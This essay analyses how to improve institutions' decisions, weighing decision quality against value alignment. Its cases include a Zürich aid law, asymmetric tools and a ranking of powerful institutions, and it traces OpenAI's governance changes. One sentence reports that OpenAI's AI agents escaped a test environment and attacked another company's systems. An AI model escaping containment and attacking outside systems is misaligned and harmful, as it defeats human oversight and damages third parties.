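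Vaintrob saw no clear argument that a technique for making better decisions would also improve an institution's aims, and compared the question to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that AI systems will not necessarily come to share similar goals as they become more intelligent. But Vaintrob described voting reforms that make representatives reflect voters' preferences more accurately as a possible exception. Marie Buhl and Tom Barnes, then also interns at Rethink Priorities, had assessed which features of democracy are good for the long-term future, and gave accurate representation 8 out of 10, largely because it seems to reduce the risk of authoritarianism and of war between great powers. Vaintrob classified such reforms as value-neutral, but a commenter who had advised the British government thought that bringing a government closer to its voters' interests plainly changed its aims.

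The classification matters because a strict policy of helping only good institutions would withhold such reforms from the governments that need them most. In the same invented example, a reform that raises the harmful institution's decision quality from 0.5 to 0.6 and its alignment from −0.8 to −0.5 reduces its yearly harm from 4 to 3. Raising alignment to about −0.67 would be enough to cancel the extra harm from better decisions. So anyone who wants to turn an institution away because of its aims should first ask whether the help would change those aims.

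People sometimes disagree about whether a reform improves an institution's decision quality or its value alignment. Moss described an American health insurer whose stated goal is its patients' health but which uses predatory methods to grow and to enrich its most important stakeholders. Vaintrob would count bringing the insurer's conduct into line with its stated goal as an increase in value alignment, but the Effective Institutions Project lists the match between stated and actual goals as part of decision quality. Two funders could therefore agree on the facts about the insurer and still disagree about whether this reform was value-neutral.

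Well-meaning institutions that defeat their own purposes raise a different problem. Vaintrob gives them negative decision quality, as with the clumsy animal welfare group that turns the public against its cause. If the group's alignment is 0.5 and its decision quality is −0.2, its benefit is −0.10. If its members become more devoted to animals and its alignment rises to 0.9, its benefit falls to −0.18. Vaintrob accepts this result but thinks it is strange enough to suggest a flaw in the definition of alignment. The formula also implies that an institution with bad aims and negative decision quality does good. This may occasionally be true, for example when an extremist party discredits its own ideas through incompetence.

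In the formula, raising decision quality always helps a well-meaning group, even one that starts below zero. Real groups are less predictable because decision quality has many parts, including employees' incentives, the quality of information and systems for coordination, which Vaintrob combines into a single measure. If the campaigners against nuclear power learn to coordinate their volunteers but never reconsider their plan, they will do more harm than before, assuming Aird and Shovelain are right that the plan is misguided. Good aims alone therefore don't make an institution a safe choice. Trainers also need to know whether their help will lead it to check its plans or only to carry them out faster.

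A single number for alignment also does not distinguish harmful aims from harmful side effects. One commenter objected that Vaintrob's examples of very harmful institutions do not aim at harm. Researchers who make viruses more dangerous want to improve biosecurity, and industrial farms want to make money. The commenter expected better decisions to reduce bad side effects, and added that even a selfish company depends on humanity's survival. This argument is persuasive for the virus laboratory, since an escaped virus would defeat its purpose and better risk assessment might lead it to stop. It is much less persuasive for the farm, which can make more money by keeping animals in worse conditions. A course in risk assessment could therefore make the laboratory safer and the farm more profitable, even if both had the same negative alignment score.

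Moss also described a way to choose without judging an institution as a whole. Reformers can look for a single team or policy decision where they could do good inside an organization whose overall aims are poor. For example, they might help the office in a defense ministry that prevents accidental launches, but not the office that plans invasions. The ministry might still move the money or staff it saves to the planners.

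### Helping good institutions win

So far the calculations have treated each institution's effects separately, but institutions also compete, and better decisions may determine which survive. Vaintrob imagines three companies that sell alternatives to meat, one of which uses a process that harms the environment or animals. Improving decisions at the other two could help them survive while the harmful one fails. Governments compete too, and if one comes to dominate, its culture and values may persist for a very long time.

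Picking winners in this way magnifies any mistake about who deserves to win. If a funder is only 55% sure that a victory would be good, and a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good, the expected benefit is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 of what it would be with certainty. Vaintrob notes that a tenth of an enormous effect could still be very large, but also suspects that the biggest contests are the hardest to judge. It may be fairly easy to tell which of two small companies does less harm, but almost impossible to predict the effects of one great power dominating another.

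The philosopher William MacAskill discusses a related strategy, "empowering responsible actors," in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). The essay is about a period of extremely rapid progress in AI, when a few governments and companies may make decisions with very long-lasting effects. MacAskill wants the people in charge to be competent, humble and morally serious, and to act for the benefit of all society. One argument for this is that the same people would influence many issues at once, including bioweapons and the risk of AI systems taking power.

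Another argument uses a model in which it can be better for a single decision-maker to make all the important decisions, as Forethought's essay acknowledges. Suppose the future is good only if humanity handles two separate challenges well, and each decision-maker has an even chance of handling a challenge well. If different people decide the two issues independently, the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If one person decides both, and gets either both right or both wrong, the chance is 50%. Even a somewhat worse decision-maker, with a 40% chance of getting both right, would be better than two independent ones.

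MacAskill nevertheless gives several reasons for restraint. People who try to win more power for their own values will meet resistance from everyone who stands to lose, and will often achieve less than people who pursue something others also want. They may use power less nobly than they expect, and they may be wrong about who is responsible. Forethought's essay allows for seeking influence, since the movements for abolition, women's suffrage and civil rights all spent decades building it. But other things being equal, it favors empowering other people over empowering oneself, winning influence through public argument, and building systems that distribute power. By that standard, offering a forecasting course to well-meaning health ministries in several rival countries would be better than giving one's own government an exclusive advantage.

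## The case for changing aims and for tools that favour good ones

Trainers who refuse to work with the secret police do not change the force's aims. They also have to decide which institutions deserve help, and they may decide wrongly. Reformers can avoid this choice by trying to change an institution's aims, or by building asymmetric tools, which are more useful for good purposes than for bad ones, and offering them to everyone.

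### Speaking for future generations

A body for future generations gives someone in government the job of considering people not yet born. The Future Generations Commissioner in Wales, for example, can review how public bodies take account of the long term and recommend changes, but cannot overrule those bodies. A stronger version might be able to delay a law until ministers had answered its objections.

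Suppose a town must choose between a flood wall that costs 10 million and lasts 20 years and one that costs 30 million and lasts 100. Either would prevent 1 million of damage a year. Officials who count only the next 20 years will prefer the cheap wall, which comes out 10 million ahead while the expensive one comes out 10 million behind. Suppose a commissioner then changes only their aims, by persuading them to count all 100 years. The expensive wall now comes out 70 million ahead, while building the cheap one five times comes out 50 million ahead.

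A commissioner who speaks for future people might misjudge what they will need or use their name to promote a favorite cause, and they can't dismiss the commissioner. Vaintrob thought the field included reorienting existing institutions, for example by setting up a committee to evaluate existential risks, but was unsure whether it included creating new institutions for future generations.

Considering more people's interests is not always an improvement either. The Effective Institutions Project gives the example of a nonprofit that fights for an oppressed population. It would be odd to call the nonprofit more altruistic if it began to weigh the oppressors' interests as well. The Project also expects some advocates of social justice to object to applying any single definition of the common good everywhere, because they think communities should define it for themselves. Changing aims therefore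 still requires reformers to choose values, although it removes the need to choose institutions.

### The Zürich aid initiative

In 2016 the Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit then based in Switzerland, launched a ballot initiative to make the city of Zürich give more foreign aid and spend it better. The original text would have committed 1% of the city's budget, about $87 million a year, and relied heavily on randomized trials to choose charities. The city council and influential charities reacted badly, and the Foundation's staff came to think the text had less than a 1% chance of passing. They negotiated a much smaller counterproposal with the council and withdrew the initiative. In November 2019, 70% of voters approved the counterproposal.

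The new law changed the city's aims by giving people abroad a bigger share of its money. It roughly doubled the aid budget, to about $8 million a year, according to the Effective Institutions Project, though the campaigners put the old budget at about $3 million, which would make the increase larger. The law also changed the city's method of awarding grants by requiring it to consider research on effectiveness and cost-effectiveness, which the campaign's backers believe no Swiss aid law had done before.

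The two changes reinforce each other. Suppose Zürich had been spending $4 million a year and buying one unit of wellbeing for every $1,000, or 4,000 units. Doubling the budget would bring 8,000 units, and so would halving the cost of each unit. Doing both would bring 16,000.

The Project estimated the law's benefit in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. People rate their lives from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is an improvement of one point for one person for one year. Lifting someone from 4 to 6 for three years counts as six WELLBYs. The Project was 80% confident that the law would produce between 700 and 25,000 WELLBYs a year, probably for decades.

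Its rough benchmarks were $250 per WELLBY for cash transfers to poor people and $25 for anti-malaria work that saves young children. At those rates, an extra $4 million a year would produce 16,000 WELLBYs if spent on cash transfers, or 160,000 if spent on anti-malaria work. The Project evidently expected most of Zürich's grants to do much less good than the best available charities. One obstacle is that only Swiss organizations can receive the money.

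While the Foundation was raising funds for the campaign, it put the chance of success at 9%. Allowing for that chance, the Project estimated that the campaign produced between 40 and 10,000 WELLBYs for every $100,000 spent, with a median of 1,600. The median was 400 for cash transfers and 4,000 for anti-malaria work. On these figures, the campaign was probably a better use of money than cash transfers and a worse one than fighting malaria, though the ranges overlap. The estimate would be several times higher if success were treated as certain, but an estimate used to plan another campaign should include the chance of failure.

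### When changing aims fails

The Foundation also launched ballot initiatives for animals through a project that later became independent. One would have given primates basic rights, but 74.7% of voters rejected it. A proposed federal ban on factory farming won only 37% of the vote.

Aid was an easier cause because most voters already supported it. Pomeranz and Kistler report in *Swiss public backs development aid even as politicians cut budgets* that a large majority of Swiss voters favor funding for development cooperation and only 14% want cuts. Dina Pomeranz, an economist, had publicly supported the Zürich measure. The campaign could therefore change the city's aims without changing many residents' minds, whereas a campaign for animals or future generations usually has to do both.

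A new aim can also fail after it becomes law. The Effective Institutions Project warned that Zürich could lose the expected benefits through poor implementation, for example if the rules created too much bureaucracy or gave bad incentives to charities competing for grants. The law also allows the city to reduce or cancel its aid when it runs large deficits.

Rival efforts to change aims can cancel each other out. If one group spends a million persuading a city to give more aid and another spends a million persuading it to give less, the city may end up where it started. Aird and Shovelain, who consider greater benevolence the safest kind of change, acknowledge a debate about how far moral advocacy is zero-sum in this way. A commenter on their post suspected benevolence might also be harder to increase than intelligence or power. Aird replied that this probably varies between parts of benevolence.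 For example, many people already try to make others more empathetic and peaceful, but far fewer try to make them care about the distant future.

### Moving diagonally

The Zürich law improved both the city's value alignment and the quality of its decisions. Vaintrob, who plots the two on a graph, calls this a diagonal shift and recommends it for any work meant for institutions in general. Value alignment has to improve enough that the work does not do more harm than good by strengthening institutions with bad aims. Vaintrob's examples of such work include research on systems of cooperation and broad advocacy of rationality and evidence-based decisions.

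The order of the changes also matters, and Vaintrob suggests improving an institution's aims first as an alternative to improving its aims and effectiveness together. Suppose a ministry does 4 units of harm a year and a new law will make its aims harmless in five years. Training that makes the ministry 20% more effective would add 4 units of harm over those five years if it began now, and none if it began after the law took effect.

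Vaintrob sees a version of the diagonal approach in the work of the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has argued for "truth-seeking self-aware altruistic decision-making." In *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, he lists spreading "good" values among the ways to improve the future. He had first written "enlightenment," because he thinks truth-seeking is an especially important part of ending up somewhere good. But he thinks spreading values does less to improve the future than activities that also make humanity more likely to have one.

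Some projects build tools for whoever wants them and have no contact with the institutions that will use them. Vaintrob thought such tools should probably be asymmetric.

### Tools that constrain their users

The term comes from *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2017). He called violence a symmetric weapon because it works as well for bad people as for good people. Rhetoric and documentaries are symmetric too, since a tobacco company can hire as good a filmmaker as a health agency can. People who use only symmetric weapons can win only by luck. Logical debate is asymmetric because, in ideal conditions, the side that is right can offer better evidence.

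Alexander also explained why people who are wrong might agree to use an asymmetric weapon. He imagined a psychiatrist whose patient believes their roles are reversed. She suggests that they both take the medication, and the patient agrees because he expects it to cure her. This works only with people who are sincerely mistaken, so a tobacco company that knows its product kills has no reason to agree.

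Debate has this advantage only under demanding conditions. Alexander's conditions were that two people choose to talk, respect each other, stick to one subject and have no audience cheering them on. He thought ideal conditions might never occur, and that even good debate changes minds slowly and partially.

Carl Shulman applied the idea to institutions in a comment on Aird and Shovelain's post. Many resources, such as money, can serve almost any goal. Other sources of power limit what people can do with it:

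- Norms of rigorous, reproducible science give prestige to researchers who get real results, but make it harder for them to use that prestige to promote bogus ones.
- Elections give politicians power but push them toward actions that voters approve of.
- GiveWell, which evaluates charities, can gain great influence over donors, but it could not send most of them to a charity that had failed in large randomized trials.

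Shulman thought altruists should put special weight on tools that favor correct views, "like science, debate, and betting," while selfish people would have more use for flexible power. Stefan Schubert, another researcher, restated the argument, saying that instead of empowering people who seem benevolent and intelligent, reformers could create structures, norms and practices that enable anyone to do good effectively.

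Betting shows how such a constraint works. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to make resources scarce, bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. They fell, and Ehrlich had to pay. His skill as a writer could not change the result. The two men later considered a second bet on more measures, but it never took place. The World Economic Forum's *This is how to settle public debates* (2016) blames this partly on their dislike of each other and recommends that a neutral party, such as a think tank, arrange such bets. Even a well-arranged bet settles only what its terms cover, and five metal prices are a small part of the question of whether population growth is harmful.

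A bet also favours accurate beliefs whatever the bettor wants. Secret police officers who had to bet on their predictions would learn to predict better, and dissidents would suffer for it. Alexander moves quickly from people who are correct to people who are good. That step is plausible for a moral debate, where people with bad aims have to defend them, but much less plausible for a tool that people use privately to find out facts.

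Elections have a different bias, toward whatever voters approve of, even if it harms foreigners. The political theorist Samuel Bagg defends elections without claiming that average voters judge reliably. He argues that competitive elections, universal suffrage and discretionary state power make it harder for elites to entrench themselves, because they reserve some forms of power for ordinary citizens. On this view, elections are valuable because they protect people from rulers who can't be removed, even if they do little to produce wise policies.

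LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* cites Davis Kingsley's warning that a strategy can favour "the bad guys." A network of informers, for example, is more useful to a government that fears its citizens than to one they support.

Alexander later worried that debate might sometimes belong in this group. In *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) he argued that more study and discussion can lead people further from the truth before leading them closer, if the easy arguments favor one side and the difficult ones the other. For example, he thought the United States should pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year, though only 9% of Americans thought members of Congress should earn more. The raise would cost about $2 per person and pay for itself many times over if it attracted people who made slightly better decisions. But he expected to lose the argument on television, where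 an opponent would only have to mention poor single mothers.

Alexander's larger example was early twentieth-century Britain. In his account, people who knew more economics and social science were more likely to be socialists, and the best arguments against central planning did not yet exist. The example assumes that those socialists were wrong. He still favored reasoning, but he recommended trying ideas on a small scale first and giving unpopular ones time to develop.

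Even a tool that favors good institutions may not favor them enough. In the invented example of ten institutions, the harmful one had so much power that it outweighed the nine benign ones by 8 to 4.5. A tool offered to all ten would have to help the benign ones almost twice as much as the harmful one to do any good overall.

### Testing four kinds of AI tool

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt returned to decision-making tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. They argued that people worried about existential risk should speed up particular uses of AI, including tools for understanding the world and for coordination. Companies will build many of these anyway, so in some cases the gain might be only a few months, but that could matter if a tool then arrives before the danger it protects against.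 They thought perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this. 80,000 Hours, whose article drew heavily on theirs, was more cautious about how many people should do this work.

Forethought followed this in 2026 with a series of design sketches to help people imagine such tools and encourage others to build them. The tools in the series differ widely in their potential for misuse, which depends largely on who benefits from a tool and whether its users can keep the benefits to themselves.

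Public fact-checking does well on both questions. Everyone can read a published verdict, and it helps people who make true claims more than people who make false ones. This depends on readers responding to corrections. Alexander describes two research teams that disagreed about whether corrections make people cling harder to false beliefs, then designed a larger study together and found that they usually do not. 80,000 Hours considers AI fact-checkers much safer to build than tools that rely on strategic planning or persuasion, which might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. The main weakness is that a ruler who secretly controlled a fact-checking service that everyone trusted would have a better propaganda tool than before.

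Forecasting is easier to keep private. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes a possible tool that would answer typed questions about the future as well as a top human forecaster. If such a tool predicts a drought and the forecast is published, farmers can plant different crops and the government can store grain. If only one grain merchant sees the forecast, the merchant can buy cheaply from farmers who don't know what is coming. 80,000 Hours expects the market to build forecasting tools for profitable uses such as financial trading, but sees less commercial pressure to build them for other questions. That is a reason for charities and governments to pay for public forecasts. Publishing forecasts removes the merchant's advantage, but the secret police can read them too, so publication doesn't make forecasting asymmetric.

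Negotiation aids can help both sides or only one. Suppose two companies would normally agree on a deal worth 40 to each. A shared system that compares thousands of possible terms might find one worth 50 to each. But if only one company has a system, it might use it to calculate that the other would accept as little as 30, and then take 50 for itself without increasing the total of 80. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI intermediaries that could use both sides' sensitive information without revealing it, which would favour shared systems. Outsiders can still lose, as customers do when companies fix prices together. Forethought calls speeding up coordination technology in general "somewhat fraught" for such reasons, and is not yet confident about which versions are best.

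Verification of agreements is harder for one side to exploit, because it works only if the other side trusts it. If two fishing fleets agree to limit their catch, each gains from a system that reliably counts the other's fish, but each must let the system count its own. As with the constraint Shulman admired in science and elections, nobody gets the benefit without accepting the limit. But the system enforces whatever the parties have agreed. It could help a price-fixing cartel catch members who undercut the agreed price, so that customers, who are not parties to the agreement, pay more.

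Monitoring people who haven't agreed to it is riskier. Forethought hopes that AI could detect someone building a weapon without exposing everyone else's private life. An operator such as a secret police force would want to remove the limits on what the system reports, so the people being monitored benefit only if the operator can't remove them.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. They are especially wary of tools that make commitments binding, because such tools can make threats believable as well as promises. A blackmailer's victim may refuse to pay if carrying out the threat would hurt the blackmailer too. Refusing is much more dangerous if a machine will carry out the threat automatically, and rivals may race to commit themselves first. Binding commitments could also lock in humanity's choices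 before people are wise enough to choose well, and the parties might be unable to correct a mistake even if everyone recognised it.

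## Can outsiders judge an institution's aims, and do the aims last?

Anyone who wants to help only good institutions, or to make other institutions better, has to decide which aims are good. Many people who sympathize with the reformers' work are uneasy about letting them decide this, because nobody elected them.

The unease appears in the working group's survey, reported in the Effective Institutions Project's *Refining improving institutional decision-making as a cause area*. Of the 43 people who commented on the definition of the field, some objected to its phrase about effective altruism for tactical reasons. One respondent thought outsiders would be suspicious of people who wanted institutions "aligned with our ideology," and another thought the field's comparative advantage lay elsewhere. Those who wanted reformers to follow institutions' own preferences objected on principle.

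These critics came mostly from within the effective altruism movement. Among the respondents who described themselves, about nine in ten belonged to the movement, about nine in ten lived in North America, Western Europe or Australia, and two-thirds were between 24 and 34. If such a group judged which of the world's ministries were good or bad, officials in Nairobi or Jakarta could fairly question its authority to do so. People who already worked on institutional decisions were less worried about addressing goals. Among them, 77% considered setting goals and strategies at least somewhat in scope, compared with 50% of everyone else. Experience may have changed their minds, or people who care about goals may be more likely to take such jobs.

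### The democratic objection

*Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) sets out a democratic argument that applies to reformers as well as scientists. On this view, a policy decision is the right one for a democracy if it responds to the values of the people the policymaker represents. When advisers let their own values shape their advice, they make part of the decision themselves, although nobody chose them and their values probably differ from the public's. The argument therefore supports the ideal of a neutral adviser, who supplies facts and leaves the choice to officials.

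Roussos also describes a defense of neutrality from the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought the public would trust science and act on its results only if scientists were looking for nothing but the truth. Similarly, if trainers choose clients by their values, a ministry that hears about the policy may start to wonder whether the trainers' forecasts are slanted too.

The democratic argument is strongest against reformers who use private access to officials to change an elected government's aims. It is much weaker against the Zürich aid campaign, because 70% of voters approved the result. It hardly applies to a secret police force that serves an unelected ruler, because the police have no public mandate to override. Trainers who turn down a client don't take a decision away from anyone. But if most of the foundations that pay for such training held the same opinions, their refusals would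 start to influence which governments are competent.

### Whether help can be neutral

Following an institution's own preferences does not avoid the problem of judging its aims if serving those aims amounts to endorsing them. Trainers who help a factory farm plan better have in practice accepted that the animals' interests don't count. "Endorse" may be too strong, since a plumber can fix the pipes at police headquarters without approving of the police. But the trainers can foresee the effects of their help, and they are responsible for those effects even if they call the help neutral.

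Philosophers of science have made a more precise version of this objection. Roussos recounts Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must first decide how strong the evidence needs to be, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an adviser to a health ministry has to say whether an outbreak is coming. If a false alarm costs 1 million and a missed outbreak costs 9 million more than a timely response, the ministry should act whenever the probability is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the ministry ignores harm to migrants and so counts only 1 million of the 9 million, the threshold rises to 50%. An adviser who thinks the probability is 30% can't answer yes or no without deciding whether harm to migrants counts.

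The adviser can report the 30% and let the minister choose the threshold. The forecasting course trains people to do this, so forecasting comes closer to neutrality than most advice does. But Roussos points out that scientists also suggest policies, judge which ones would work and help officials decide which questions matter. Someone has to choose to forecast cholera rather than desertions from the army. Of the four elements of decision quality that the Effective Institutions Project lists, only accurate judgment is close to neutral. Widening the options and directing attention to important decisions both require a view of what is promising or important.

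The distinction between value-neutral and value-aligned work is still useful. Reformers can avoid choosing institutions by their aims or trying to change those aims, but their work may have political effects even then.

### Experts and autocrats

William Easterly, an economist at New York University, worries about that political effect. In *The Tyranny of Experts*, a book about foreign aid, he argues that governments and aid agencies mistake poverty for a technical problem when it is "really about a shortage of rights" (quoted in Finance & Development's *Development by Way of Rights*, 2014). According to a Carnegie Endowment review (2014), he blames a lack of respect for liberty among both would-be developers and the governments of poor countries. He objects to experts, often foreign, deciding a people's future with their government's bureaucrats. "Morally neutral approaches to poverty do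 not exist," he writes, as quoted by the Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors.

Suppose foreign experts help an autocrat's agriculture ministry distribute fertilizer efficiently. Harvests improve, and the ruler takes the credit. The ministry also gains an accurate list of farmers and a reliable way to reward the loyal ones and cut off the rest. The farmers now depend more on the ruler, even though the experts never discussed politics.

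Reviewers had doubts about Easterly's evidence. The Finance & Development reviewer loved his premise and conclusions but was much less happy with the 300 pages in between. A reviewer on a World Bank blog called the book "a meandering mélange of anecdotes," though with some sharper passages on how hard it is to measure the relationship between autocracy and growth. The book may therefore be a weak guide to whether rights make countries richer. Neutral improvement raises a narrower concern, that help given through a government can strengthen it against its citizens. This could be true even if autocracies grew as fast as democracies. How much it matters depends on the kind of help, because a better register of addresses is useful to the police, whereas a vaccine protects a child equally well under either kind of government.

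Easterly's worry and the democratic objection support opposite answers to whether reformers should judge an institution's aims. Reformers impose their own values if they judge the aims, but strengthen whoever is in charge if they refuse to. Both options involve a political choice, so it makes sense to look for standards that more people could accept.

### Several standards, or a low one

One answer is to judge each reform by several standards, as the 2021 framework allows. The Effective Institutions Project admitted that the people who wrote the framework were largely English-speaking professionals from industrialized countries with representative governments, and that they drew on consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. If a reform looks good by several standards, people don't need to trust any one of them as much.

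This works only if the standards really differ. The Project's two standards, wellbeing and existential risk, both depend on the total consequences for everyone affected. Neither includes the view that a government must never violate certain rights, whatever the total. A better test would include at least one standard chosen by people who disagree with the reformers.

Another answer is to set a low bar, as the Project does by recommending better techniques for institutions that meet a "minimal threshold" of not using them to harm the rest of the world. Moss later gave similar advice in a discussion of the Project's work. He thought it might be "premature or unwise" to strengthen an institution with tools like forecasting if reformers aren't confident that its priorities are sufficiently aligned with society's.

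A minimal standard might exclude institutions that torture prisoners, jail peaceful critics or attack neighboring countries. Most people would accept this standard, including many who live under governments that fail it, and it excludes the secret police without requiring any theory of the good life. But it doesn't help much in judging a large online retailer, a democracy's defense ministry or a company building advanced AI. Such institutions may meet the standard and still do great harm, and reasonable people disagree about how to weigh their side effects.

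### Forty-one institutions

The Effective Institutions Project set out to compare such institutions in its 2022 analysis. It began with 1,207 candidates, taken from existing lists of large employers, foundations, universities and companies, and added government bodies. It also counted which institutions appeared most often among the members of 55 global commissions, and asked 92 experts, of whom 30 replied, to name some of the most powerful or influential institutions in the world. The Project used these sources to draw up a short list of 77 and wrote profiles of 41, each three to five pages long. Twenty-four of the profiles were based on desk research by authors with no special knowledge of the institution, and none had been reviewed by several outside experts.

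The Project then used a model with more than 1,700 variables to estimate what a well-designed effort costing $100 million might achieve at each institution. It put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about 8%, and estimated that work on all 41 institutions could reduce that by up to 1.2 percentage points. The top ten institutions accounted for about 70% of the reduction, or roughly 0.84 points, which is the source of the headline figure of a tenth of all existential risk.

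For wellbeing over ten years, the estimates for the top ten ranged from 900 million to 7 billion WELLBYs. Spending $100 million on each institution would total $1 billion, or about $0.14 to $1.11 per WELLBY. The Project's benchmark for anti-malaria work was $25, so by its model, reforming these institutions could be roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective. The Project asked readers not to take the numbers literally. The analysis took 250 to 300 hours. Like the earlier estimate for the FDA, it gave only an upper limit that ignored accidental harm. The existential-risk ranking also depends heavily on estimates of the danger from AI, which may have come from unusually pessimistic researchers.

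Seven institutions made the top ten by both standards: Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Executive Office of the US President, the US National Security Council and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. The overlap surprised the Project, but the method partly explains it. The wellbeing estimates included what each institution might do in an extreme scenario, such as a war or a global disaster, which favors institutions that matter for existential risk.

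The ranking mostly measures how much is at stake in an institution's decisions and how easily outsiders could influence them. Each profile covered the institution's structure, possible effects on people's lives, future and capacity for change, but had no separate heading for how good its aims were. Eight of the 13 institutions that ranked highest on either list were also among those the experts most often named as powerful. Meta made both lists even though, by the Project's account, its leaders had mostly treated public criticism as a normal part of doing business.

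The Project avoided an overall verdict on the Politburo by suggesting work on particular subjects, namely climate change, biological risks and AI safety, where the Chinese government would see its own citizens' welfare at stake. It expected people and organizations in China to be better placed to do this work. Working on these subjects requires much less agreement about values than judging the Communist Party would. The risk is that the Politburo will apply the skills it learns on one subject to others.

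Readers questioned how the Project had measured openness to influence. One argued that the top of the list reflected importance much more than capacity for change. Moss, who led the analysis, replied that the model already assumed that large, bureaucratic institutions, or ones socially distant from effective altruism, would be harder to influence. He also thought the critic might be overrating the difficulty, and mentioned that he shared seven LinkedIn connections with the White House chief of staff. Such connections may well help in practice, but they are not evidence that an institution's aims are good, and the democratic objection is to this kind of private access.

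The same critic also questioned whether an institution's aims last. The Project had praised the president's office for being able to change its structure and priorities with unusual ease, but the next president can reverse those changes just as easily.

### OpenAI's first eleven years

OpenAI's founders tried to secure its aims through its legal structure. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across many kinds of intellectual work) benefits all of humanity. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million, an unprecedented grant for such work at the time, and Karnofsky joined its board. Helen Toner, who had also worked at Open Philanthropy, later replaced him.

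OpenAI soon changed its structure because it needed money. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns at no more than 100 times what they put in. In 2022, when OpenAI had about 250 employees, the Effective Institutions Project still thought the company's small size and "altruistic roots" would make it relatively open to correction. But the Project also reported fears that OpenAI was putting too much effort into making AI more capable and too little into safety. Several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had already left to found a competitor, Anthropic. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board, which still included Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

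OpenAI's *Our structure* describes how the company reorganized again in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission and consider everyone it affects as well as its shareholders. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. All shareholders now owned ordinary stock, with no cap on returns.

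State officials had some say in OpenAI's recapitalization. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the plans for a year and a half. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he announced concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety.

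OpenAI says its mission hasn't changed, and in *Built to benefit everyone* it claims to have the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation does have considerable legal powers. Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its whole 26% stake. Bracy thinks the US securities regulator should look into the arrangement.

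The powers protect the mission only if the people who hold them want to use them. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by campaigners a year after the deal, found that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board, where they had to consider investors' interests. The Foundation appointed one of the other two, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, about six weeks before a deadline in its agreement with California. The campaigners also criticized OpenAI for removing explicit references to safety from its mission statement and for dissolving four safety teams in roughly two years. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked systems at another company, Hugging Face, and California opened an investigation.

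Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI delayed selling shares to the public for safety's sake or to get a better price. The company filed preliminary papers in June 2026, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that Altman announced a delay in September and gave AI safety as the reason. By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Meanwhile, it was trying to raise up to $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation, having lowered both figures because investors had shown less interest than it hoped.

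Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), citing the New York Times, ranks the OpenAI Foundation as the richest charity in the United States. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), or about 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at the end of the year. This comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation had owned the shares for only two months and shares in a private company are hard to sell. Nearly all of its wealth depends on the company's value, and it will receive many more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a way to align the mission with commercial success, but it also gives the Foundation, which is supposed to guard the mission, a strong financial reason to want the company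 to grow.

It is still debatable whether OpenAI's aims have changed. The Foundation could still use its powers to put safety ahead of profit, and delaying a share sale would be an example if safety was the real reason. But the case does show that a donor's influence can fade much sooner than the organization's capabilities. Open Philanthropy's grant led to a board seat, which people connected with Open Philanthropy held for some years. The $30 million grant probably explains very little of what OpenAI can do today, since it is tiny compared with what the company has raised since.

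OpenAI's success seems to have put pressure on its original structure. It said it changed the structure in 2019 because it needed to expand its research, and again in 2025 partly because it needed to raise capital. Few institutions need so much money, so this may not be typical. Zürich's previous aid law lasted nearly 50 years, and the campaigners expected their new one to last between 25 and 80. Far fewer people have a reason to fight over the purpose of an aid budget of $8 million a year.

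### When skills outlast aims

Government records can acquire a new purpose without any change in the agency that keeps them. The US Internal Revenue Service collects addresses to administer taxes. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security signed a memorandum that let immigration officers ask the tax agency to check the names and addresses of people they wanted to deport. Federal judges have disagreed about whether this was legal. As with population registers in wartime, the records were useful to immigration officers because tax officials had kept them well.

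The Effective Institutions Project's 2021 framework includes a question about how long a reform's effects will last, and treats the answer as a single number. It would be better to estimate separately how long the skills and the aims will last. Suppose training lets an institution do 1 extra unit of good a year while its aims are good, but 3 extra units of harm a year if they turn bad. Each year there is a 5% chance that good aims turn bad for good. The chance that they are still good in year *t* is 0.95ᵗ, so the expected effect that year is

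0.95ᵗ − 3(1 − 0.95ᵗ) = 4 × 0.95ᵗ − 3.

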